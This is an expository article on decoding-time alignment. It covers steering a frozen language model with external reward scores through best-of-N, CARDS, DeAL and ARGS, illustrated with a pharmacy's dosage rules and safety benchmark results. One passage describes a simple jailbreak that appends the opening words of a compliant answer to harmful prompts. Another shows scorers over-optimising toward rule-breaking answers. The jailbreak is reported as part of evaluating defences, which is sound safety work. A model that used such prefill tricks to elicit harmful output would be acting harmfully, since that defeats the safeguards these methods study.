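# Decoding-time alignment with external reward functions, and the cost of a new reward model for each safety specification

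## Steering a frozen language model with an external score

Decoding-time alignment methods control what a language model writes while keeping its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, frozen. A separate function scores text as the model produces it, and the scores influence which continuation or finished answer reaches the user. Many papers call this approach inference-time or test-time alignment. The more familiar approach is to train the model further until its ordinary output is acceptable, which takes a lot of computing and must be repeated when the objective changes.

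Objectives change because different settings call for different rules. A specification here means a written set of safety or security rules on what a model's output may and may not contain in a given setting. A pharmacy might let its chat assistant repeat the dosage printed on a medicine's leaflet but forbid it to recommend a dose for a particular customer. A hospital running the same model for its own doctors might permit both. Few organisations can afford to train a large model for each specification. In the talk *Alignment on the Fly*, Huang described wanting a model of 400 billion parameters but having the hardware to train one of perhaps 7 billion.

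### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their total, which gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a response $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

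$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Once the network has computed the next-token probabilities, a decoder, an ordinary program, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and top-$k$ sampling limits the draw to the $k$ most probable. The decoder can also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, so that a low temperature comes close to greedy decoding and a high one spreads the choice more evenly. The same weights therefore produce different text under different decoders, and most decoding-time alignment acts after the network computes the probabilities and before the decoder picks a token.

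### Four parts that can fail separately

Discussions of "the reward" often conflate four things. The specification is the pharmacy's document. The reward function $r(x,y)$ scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and stands in for the document during generation. The base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen language model. The decoding rule combines the base model's probabilities with the reward function's scores to determine the output.

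This division predates its use with language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it, to separate what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. One advantage they listed is that developers can check whether the reward function is aligned separately from whether the behaviour is. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) similarly divided text generation into defining a target distribution and approximating it, each of which can fail in its own way.

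Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dose to a customer. If the reward function scored that response highly, the reward function is at fault, and a stronger decoding rule would make such responses more likely. If the score was low, either the decoding rule gave it too little weight or the base model produced no better candidates. An engineer can often tell these cases apart by scoring the offending response again alongside an acceptable one.

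A reward function, or scorer, is whatever supplies the score, and it may be a hand-written program. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, note that a program is enough for some constraints, such as rules about which words must appear, but that safety and factuality are usually too nuanced and need a scorer learned from data. For the pharmacy's rule, for example, a short program can find a figure followed by "mg", but it will have much more trouble telling whether that figure is quoted from the leaflet or given as advice to the person asking.

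### What a reward model learns

A reward model is a reward function that developers learn from labelled or compared responses. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into numbers by assuming that each response has a hidden reward $r^*$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap:

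$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, developers take a dataset $\mathcal D$ of such comparisons, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, and minimise

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

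Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, with the strongest push on pairs that the reward model currently ranks incorrectly. The reward model often starts as a copy of a language model, with one extra layer that outputs a single score instead of token probabilities.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the loss, so a score of zero has no built-in meaning such as "just compliant". An operator who wants to block everything below a cut-off has to determine the cut-off separately.

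The loss is computed from the labellers' choices rather than from the specification, so the reward model learns any rules the labellers followed only through those choices. The resulting models are fairly inaccurate. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and it ranked 74.58% of validation pairs correctly. A small safety reward model that Mudgal and colleagues trained reached 69.6% on a test set of 500 pairs. Some of the error probably comes from the labels. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, although on different data.

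### The tilted distribution

Korbak and colleagues show why maximizing expected reward is a bad objective for a language model. The optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, or splits it among ties, so the model loses its variety and, in practice, becomes less fluent. This problem would remain even if the reward function were perfect.

The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over responses drawn from the new distribution $\pi$, the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become:

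$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective for a prompt $x$ is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the price of departing from the base model. The penalty does a second job when the reward is learned. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, it holds the output near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

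The best $\pi$ has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing by its total makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

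Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. This tilted distribution is the base model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward, then renormalised. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

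For example, if the base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the tilted probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 with $\beta=1$, and about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 with $\beta=0.5$. As $\beta$ grows, the probabilities return to the base model's, and as it shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards changes nothing because $Z(x)$ cancels it, so it doesn't matter here that a Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero point. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward.

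### Why exact sampling fails at scale

The formula is defined over whole responses, so $Z(x)$ has one term for each possible response, and there are too many terms to sum. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about $10^{430}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Generating one token at a time does not avoid the sum. Under the tilted distribution the correct probability of the next token is

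$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big],$$

and the expectation runs over every way in which the base model might finish the response. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the cost with a much simpler request, the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", which already requires a sum over all the texts that do.

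Results from complexity theory suggest that no efficient method for exact steering exists in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that even computing the total probability of responses that end at a prescribed length is #P-hard, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some efficient models and some easily checked yes-or-no rules, no efficient token-by-token generator can produce exactly the set of responses that obey the rule. Both results rely on worst cases built for the proofs, so a particular safety rule may still be easy to enforce on a particular model, but they rule out an efficient exact method that works for every model and rule.

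A decoder can sample exactly without knowing $Z(x)$ if the reward has a known maximum $r_{\max}$. It draws a complete response from the base model, accepts it with probability $e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and otherwise starts again. On average, this takes between six and seven draws in the three-response case with $\beta=0.5$, and a million under a strict rule that only one base response in a million satisfies. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) describes such rejection sampling as trivial in principle but possibly very inefficient in practice.

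Practical methods therefore approximate. Some sample a limited number of complete responses and choose among them by score. For example, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, sample from a small auxiliary model and prove that the result approximates the large model's tilted distribution. Other methods adjust the choice of each token using an estimate of the finished response's score. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that sampling methods are also limited by the base model, since a decoder can select good candidates only if the base model produces some.

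### Training on the reward, or decoding with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pursues the same objective by changing the model's weights. Rafailov and colleagues describe its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they let the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model and update the weights to raise $J$, most often with an algorithm called PPO. After training, the language model runs without the reward model, at its normal speed and with an ordinary decoder.

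Decoding-time alignment keeps the reward model from RLHF but drops the last training phase. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, RLHF trains the model's weights to bring its distribution close to $\pi^*$, while decoding-time methods try to sample from $\pi^*$ directly. RLHF requires a training run for each objective, after which generating a response takes relatively little computation. Decoding with a score avoids that run but adds computation to every response, and Mudgal and colleagues warn that a learned safety scorer may be comparable in size to the base model.

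How often the rules change matters a good deal. Khanov and colleagues object that developers must repeat PPO whenever they alter the reward model. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, make the same objection to fine-tuning in general and add that changing the base model also forces a repeat. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still trains the preferences into the language model's weights, so new preferences require new training. Some operators cannot train the model at all, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists as an advantage of inference-time methods that they remain usable when the weights are frozen or inaccessible.

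### From attribute control to reward guidance

The first methods of this kind had simpler targets than a specification. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, towards a topic or a sentiment. It kept the weights fixed and adjusted the network's internal activations at each token, using gradients from a word list or a classifier of about 1,000 parameters. *GeDi*, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), was faster because it used a 345-million-parameter model to reweight the next-token probabilities of a larger GPT-2 directly. It took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 for the unguided model, and was used to make the output less toxic. Yang and Klein then trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the completed text would have the desired attribute. Their method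 needed only the base model's logits, and it completed Shakespeare's couplets with correct metre and rhyme 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and 0% for PPLM. In 2023 and 2024, the controlled decoding of Mudgal and colleagues and the ARGS method of Khanov and colleagues replaced the attribute classifier with the kind of reward model that RLHF uses. Khanov and colleagues presented decoding-time alignment as a way to follow new reward signals without extensive retraining.

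Freezing the language model avoids retraining it, but the scorer still has to be trained. The reward model in the ARGS experiments was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter network, and someone had to gather the comparisons used to train it. Huang's more recent reward model scores each next token but still learns from preference data on whole responses. Einbinder and colleagues list the need to train a classifier among their method's limitations and ask model providers to release theirs. After training on four topics, GeDi could steer towards new ones from a keyword alone, an early hint that a scorer might not need retraining for each specification. But a topic is far simpler than a page of rules about medicines. When the pharmacy rewrites its page, the language model can stay as it is, but the scorer may have to be trained again.

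## Scoring whole responses, segments and lookahead continuations

Even if the pharmacy already has a scorer that works for its current rules, the decoding rule must still set how much text the base model writes before each score. Developers train reward models on complete responses, so those are the most reliable to score, but if the first sentence contains a violation, the rest of the generated text is wasted. Scoring earlier avoids that waste but may misjudge an unfinished response. Best-of-N scores finished responses, Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS) scores a response segment by segment, and DeAL scores short trial continuations before committing to a token.

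### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the decoder samples $N$ complete responses from the base model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no cut-off because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

Suppose 20% of the base model's responses to a prompt break the rules, and the scorer always ranks a compliant response above a violating one. Best-of-N then returns a violation only if all $N$ samples are violations, which has probability $0.2^N$. That is 4% with two samples and 0.16% with four.

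Selection also moves the output away from the base model. Writing $\pi_N$ for the distribution of the selected response, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for every prompt

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula follows from ranking responses by score. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's probability that lies on responses scoring lower than a given one. If that response is one of the $N$ samples, it is selected when the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples may be the selected one, so best-of-N multiplies the response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor over selected responses is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb E[\log u]$, and $\mathbb E[\log u]=-1/N$. The formula is exact if ties never occur and no single response has a noticeable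 probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound.

For $N=4$ the bound is $1.39-0.75=0.64$. The true divergence in the example above is only 0.21 if the scorer only separates compliant from violating responses and the decoder breaks ties at random. The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$, so a response that the base model produces once in a million samples stays rare after selection. But low-ranked responses almost disappear. With four samples, a response at the tenth percentile keeps 0.4% of its former probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) captures this loss by also bounding the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the base model's responses. That bound is $N-1-\log N$, which is 1.6 for four samples and 16 for twenty.

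The 0.16% figure depends on a scorer that misses nothing. Suppose instead that it overlooks one violation in ten. Each sample then has an 80% chance of being compliant, an 18% chance of being a violation that the scorer detects and a 2% chance of being one that it misses. The outcome depends on how the missed violations score against compliant responses:

| $N$ | KL bound | Violations returned, perfect scorer | Missed violations tie with compliant responses | Missed violations score highest |
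|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.0003% | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 2.05 | about 0 | 2.4% | 33.2% |

If missed violations tie with compliant responses, the decoder picks at random among the top scorers, and 2 in 82 of those are violations. With four samples, it therefore fails about sixteen times as often as it would with a perfect scorer, and more samples hardly help. Missed violations might instead score higher than compliant responses, for example because a confident dose recommendation reads as more helpful than a referral to the pharmacist. In this simple case of over-optimisation, best-of-N returns a missed violation whenever the samples include one, and with twelve or more samples it fails more often than unsteered decoding.

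The calculation also assumes a 20% failure rate on every prompt, but the rate could vary widely between prompts and still average 20%. If the base model never fails on half the prompts and fails 40% of the time on the other half, four samples and a perfect scorer leave a violation rate of 1.3%. If it always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, the rate stays at 20% however many samples best-of-N draws.

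The measured gains from best-of-N can be far smaller than the ideal ones. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the responses. The attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a harmful response, was 71% for Mistral-7B-Instruct alone and 67% with best-of-N. If the scorer were perfect and every prompt had the same failure rate, four samples would have cut the rate to 25% and twenty samples to 0.1%. For an older model, llama-7b, best-of-N lowered the rate from 100% to 95%. The shortfall is probably due partly to the reward models, which had learned general preferences rather than a safety specification, and partly to prompts on which nearly every sample was harmful.

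Best-of-N also wastes computation. In timing tests by Li and colleagues, it drew 20 samples of 128 tokens, so the base model ran 2,560 times to produce one 128-token response. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) describes a common variant that replaces the fixed $N$ with a score threshold and samples until one response reaches it, so easy prompts finish early. A version that Li and colleagues timed needed a third fewer base-model calls than best-of-N on Mistral, but almost as many on llama-7b.

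### Rejecting one segment at a time

Li and colleagues' method, CARDS, applies rejection to short segments, which can save many tokens. Suppose a response has eight segments of 16 tokens, and the base model writes each one acceptably half the time. A decoder that rejects whole responses needs 256 drafts on average, or 32,768 tokens. A decoder that redraws only the bad segments needs an average of two tries per segment, or 256 tokens in all.

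A segment ends where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. CARDS measures the uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$,

$$H(t)=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and closes the segment just before token $t$ if $H(t)$ reaches a threshold. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and $\log m$ when $m$ tokens are equally likely. The threshold for llama-7b was 3.0, equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens, and for Mistral it was 2.0, equivalent to about seven. The rationale is that a language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less so at the start of a new one, so the cuts tend to leave complete units of meaning. CARDS also cuts any segment that grows too long, for example at 32 tokens, and the paper recommends a threshold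 that gives five to ten segments per response.

The reward model then scores the prompt together with all the text so far, including the new segment. CARDS accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\!\Big(1,\;e^{(r(x,y_{\le t})-\tau(t))/\beta}\Big),\qquad \tau(t)=r_0+\frac{t}{n}\,(r^\star-r_0),$$

where $n$ is the maximum length, $r^\star$ is the target score for the finished response, and $r_0$ is a starting threshold, set halfway between the score of the prompt alone and the target. The llama-7b experiments used $r^\star=8.5$, $n=128$ and $\beta=0.7$. If the prompt alone scores 4.5, the threshold starts at 6.5 and reaches 7.5 after 64 tokens. At that point CARDS always accepts a segment that brings the score to 7.5 or more. It accepts one that brings the score to 6.8 with probability 37%, and one that brings it to 5.5 with probability 6%. After a rejection, the decoder discards only the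 new segment and draws another from the same place. The threshold rises because longer texts score higher on average.

The method lets some weak segments through because it aims to sample from the tilted distribution, not maximise the score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defends this aim, citing evidence that sampling copes better than maximisation with imperfect scorers of partial text. It also constructs a case in which algorithms designed to maximise the reward obtain less of it than algorithms designed to sample. An operator with a rule that must never be broken can still set $\beta$ close to zero, which turns the threshold into a strict cut-off.

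On llama-7b, CARDS needed 833 base-model calls and 39 reward-model calls per response, and it took 76 minutes to produce 100 responses, compared with 235 for best-of-N. On Mistral, CARDS took 48 minutes and best-of-N took 237. ARGS, which scores candidates at every token, ran the base model only 128 times per response but the reward model 5,120 times, and it was as slow as best-of-N. *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines best-of-N with a tree search over partial responses, was the next fastest after CARDS, taking 96 minutes on llama-7b and 63 on Mistral.

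These savings are harder to obtain on a busy server, which normally generates responses in batches. The segments of different responses end at different tokens, so the batched version of CARDS ends them all at once when their average uncertainty is high. With batches of four on Mistral, the mean reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and base-model calls rose from 568 to 927. *STARS* (2025) drops the uncertainty rule and ends a segment every 15 or 30 tokens. It compares the two approaches on 300 prompts, including how many tokens each rejection wastes, and concludes that fixed segments are robust and more efficient to serve.

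CARDS was better than best-of-N at raising reward scores in its experiments, but much higher scores brought only slightly safer responses. On Mistral, the mean reward rose from 5.05 to 12.49, as measured by the same reward model that steered the output, while attack success on AdvBench fell only from 71% to 63%. On 200 prompts from SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, attack success fell from 85% to 82%. For llama-7b, it fell from 100% to 93% on AdvBench and from 96% to 91% on SafeRLHF.

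### Whether a score on unfinished text means anything

Exact sampling would weight each candidate segment, like each token, by the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over its possible completions. CARDS uses two approximations to reduce this to a single reward-model call. It first replaces the average with $e^{V(x,y_{\le t})/\beta}$, where the value function $V$ is the expected final reward if the base model completes the text. It then replaces $V$ with the reward model's score of the text so far.

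The second replacement works only if the score of a partial response predicts the score of the finished one. Li and colleagues tested this with llama-7b on HH-RLHF and found that text cut at points of high uncertainty gave more accurate scores than text cut at fixed lengths, and that these scores correlated more closely with the final ones. But their responses were at most 128 tokens long. *TreeBoN* scored longer responses when they were a third complete and found little correlation between partial and final rewards, even for semantically complete segments. The evidence for scoring segments with an ordinary reward model is therefore limited to answers of about a paragraph, and a pharmacy whose assistant writes longer answers can't assume that it applies.

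Using a different scorer may help more than choosing better segment boundaries. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) finds that fixed-size segments are good enough with a process reward model, one trained to score intermediate steps, because its partial and final scores are positively correlated. However, Li and colleagues point out that such models are typically not designed for alignment, so an operator might have to train one for the specification, which a ready-made scorer was supposed to make unnecessary.

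The published CARDS algorithm redraws a segment until it passes, whereas *Adaptive Blockwise Search* describes a limit on the number of redraws, after which the decoder accepts the best candidate so far. With $\beta$ near zero, this limited version amounts to best-of-N on each segment, and it can likewise let a violation through if every candidate is bad. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though, best-of-N applied to blocks generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an $N$ ten times smaller than on whole responses.

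CARDS never revisits an accepted segment, so an early scoring error constrains everything that follows. Chunk-level beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial responses. It extends each with several candidate chunks of fixed length and uses the reward model to select which results to keep. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies another remedy, backtracking, which lets the decoder undo earlier text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* still used CARDS and chunk-level beam search as its segment-level baselines in June 2026.

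### Looking ahead before choosing a token

DeAL, which Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *DeAL*, present as a general framework for customised objectives, treats decoding as a search. It gives the scorer more text to work with by generating a provisional continuation. At each step the decoder takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, extends each by a fixed number of tokens with greedy decoding, and scores the result. If $\tilde y_v$ is the continuation after candidate $v$, the candidate's total is

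$$s(v)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{<t}\,v\mid x)+\lambda\,r(x,\;y_{<t}\,v\,\tilde y_v).$$

The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest total, or the top several candidates if it uses beam search, then discards the continuations and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has written "You should". The base model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, and the greedy continuation recommends a dose, which scores −2. It gives "ask" a probability of 0.1, and that continuation refers the customer to the pharmacist, which scores 1. Both candidates follow the same text, so only the candidate token's log-probability matters. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are $-0.51-2=-2.51$ for "take" and $-2.30+1=-1.30$ for "ask", so the decoder writes "ask". With $\lambda=0.5$, the totals are −1.51 and −1.80, so it writes "take". The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.6.

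Exponentiating $s(v)$ gives the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda r}$, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the tilted distribution. The reward term is approximate because DeAL uses one greedy continuation, whereas the exact formula averages over all possible completions. If that continuation is harmless, the reward will not reflect the harmful ones, even if there are many.

Lookahead has a clear advantage over scoring bare prefixes with an ordinary reward model, because the continuation may already contain the words that make a response a violation. In one experiment, DeAL looked 32 tokens ahead and scored the continuations with a hand-written program to keep news summaries within ten words. This met the limit much more often than stating the limit in the prompt did, and combining the two worked best. Without the limit in the prompt, the base model's five most probable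 tokens often led to no good short summary, so the search had none to select.

The safety experiment used MPT-7B-instruct as the base model and three reward models of 125 million parameters each. One was trained on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the helpfulness comparisons, and one on both. Human annotators judged responses to HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions from outside the training data, and to separate harmlessness and helpfulness tests from HH-RLHF. The results below are from the paper's preprint, not the version published at ACL in July 2025, and give the share of responses that annotators judged harmless or helpful.

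| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, reranked for harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DeAL, harmlessness scorer | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, scorer trained on both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

DeAL's harmlessness scorer removed every harmful answer on HarmfulQ, while a safety prompt left 37% and reranking did no better than the base model. Helpfulness, measured on a separate test, fell from 0.33 to 0.23. This drop matters because a model that refused everything would also score 1.00 on HarmfulQ. A scorer trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also scored 1.00 and doubled the base model's helpfulness, which suggests that the narrow objective caused the drop, not the search. DeAL also varies the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness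 by weighting separate scorers.

The samples appear to have been small. Every figure in the table is a rounded multiple of one-thirtieth, which would fit 30 responses per cell. If so, the drop in helpfulness amounts to three responses, and a perfect result on HarmfulQ is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The reranking result is also weak evidence about best-of-N, because beam search keeps the most probable continuations, which are often slight variants of one another. Best-of-N draws independent samples, so it is more likely to include a harmless one.

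A second test made the HarmfulQ prompts harder by appending the opening words of a compliant answer. The harmless share was 0.17 with no defence, 0.20 with a safety prompt and 0.73 with DeAL. DeAL therefore resisted this simple attack much better than the safety prompt did, although over a quarter of its answers were still harmful. On another model, Dolly-v2-3B, RLHF scored 0.80 on HarmfulQ and 0.70 on helpfulness, while DeAL with the same scorer got 0.83 and 0.53. Combining RLHF and DeAL gave 0.93 and 0.70, so an operator can add DeAL to a model that has already had safety training.

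The main drawback of lookahead is the computation it requires. With five candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens, the base model generates 160 provisional tokens for each token it keeps. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) call lookahead at every token "prohibitively expensive" and attribute its low adoption to this. They propose a significantly more efficient, speculative form of lookahead.

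### Choosing a procedure

The methods' compute use can be compared for a 128-token response. The CARDS figures were measured on llama-7b, and the DeAL figures are calculated from five candidates and a 32-token lookahead with a single beam.

| | Best-of-N, 20 samples | CARDS | DeAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model tokens | 2,560 | 833 | about 20,500 |
| Scores | 20 | 39 | 640 |
| Generation steps in sequence | 128 | about 830 | about 4,100 |
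| Access to the base model | finished text | next-token probabilities | top candidates and their probabilities |
| Text the scorer must judge | complete responses | text up to a segment's end | text plus 32 provisional tokens |

The procedures rank differently on total computation and waiting time. CARDS generates the least text, but it has to generate its segments one after another. Best-of-N generates three times as much, but an operator with enough hardware can run all the samples in parallel and return an answer in little more than the normal time. However, the user sees nothing until the samples are finished and scored, while CARDS can display each segment as soon as it passes. DeAL can extend its five candidates in parallel, but it has to generate 32 further steps before choosing each token. It is easiest to justify for short outputs, or where the operator can restrict the search to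 the few points where a violation is likely.

The pharmacy's access to the model may determine which methods it can use. If it rents a model through a service that returns only finished text, it can use best-of-N but not CARDS or DeAL. CARDS needs next-token probabilities to compute the entropy, although a version with fixed-length segments could work without them if the service lets the caller supply the beginning of a response. DeAL needs the caller to be able to supply that beginning and also needs the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

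Before building anything, an operator can test whether the scorer can judge unfinished text. The pharmacy could take finished responses that its staff have labelled, cut them where the decoder would score them, and check whether the compliant ones still rank above the violations. The scorer may well fail this test on the pharmacy's rule about doses, because "Take 400 mg every six hours" looks like a recommendation until the rest of the sentence attributes it to the leaflet. If the attribution usually appears within 32 more tokens, lookahead may be worth the extra computation. If it often comes a paragraph later, the pharmacy should score complete responses.

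## Changing the choice of each token

If a scorer could rate each candidate token directly, the decoder could write a single response without lookahead's trial continuations. But it is hard to score a response meaningfully when it has grown by only one token and is still far from finished.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant how much ibuprofen to take, and the response so far is "It is best to". The base model offers three next tokens:

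| Next token | Base probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "take" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "ask" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "read" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The value is the probability that the finished response obeys the pharmacy's rules if the base model writes the rest. The base model usually recommends a dose after "take", mentions the pharmacist after "ask", and mentions the leaflet after "read".

### Adding a weighted reward

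ARGS, the 2024 method of Khanov and colleagues, takes the $k$ most probable tokens and gives each candidate $v$ the score

$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,r(x,\,y_{<t}\,v),$$

where LM is the base model's output for the token and $w$ is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the highest score. If the values above serve as rewards and $w=1$, the scores are $0.6+0.2=0.8$ for "take", $0.3+0.8=1.1$ for "ask" and $0.1+0.9=1.0$ for "read", so the decoder writes "ask".

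This calculation uses probabilities for the first term, as Einbinder and colleagues do when they describe ARGS. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses log-probabilities in the same rule. The scores are then −0.31 for "take", −0.40 for "ask" and −1.40 for "read", so the decoder writes "take". "Ask" overtakes "take" at a weight of 0.5 with probabilities and about 1.2 with log-probabilities, and "read" overtakes "ask" at 2 and about 11, respectively. An operator therefore needs to check which form each implementation uses before copying a weight from one to another.

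Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with $k=10$ and $w=1.5$. The average reward, measured by the same reward model used to guide decoding, was 6.87, compared with about 5.75 for greedy decoding. This is a 19.56% increase, but the percentage means little because a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the increase to about 7%.

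GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts. It rated ARGS better than or equal to greedy decoding on 64.33% of them, but better than or equal to ordinary top-$k$ sampling on only 54.33%, so ARGS lost to top-$k$ sampling on nearly half the prompts. Greedy decoding was probably a weak baseline, since its output in one published example includes the same question to the user about strings of Christmas lights three times.

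ARGS takes less compute than lookahead but still needs $k$ reward scores per token. On a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a small reward model, it took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

### Why a reward model can misjudge a prefix

ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still assign any score to an unfinished response, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of the two complete responses being compared.

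An extreme case is a reward model that scores finished responses correctly but gives every prefix zero. Adding zero to each candidate token's score changes nothing, so the decoder follows the base model until the last token, when it is too late to steer the response.

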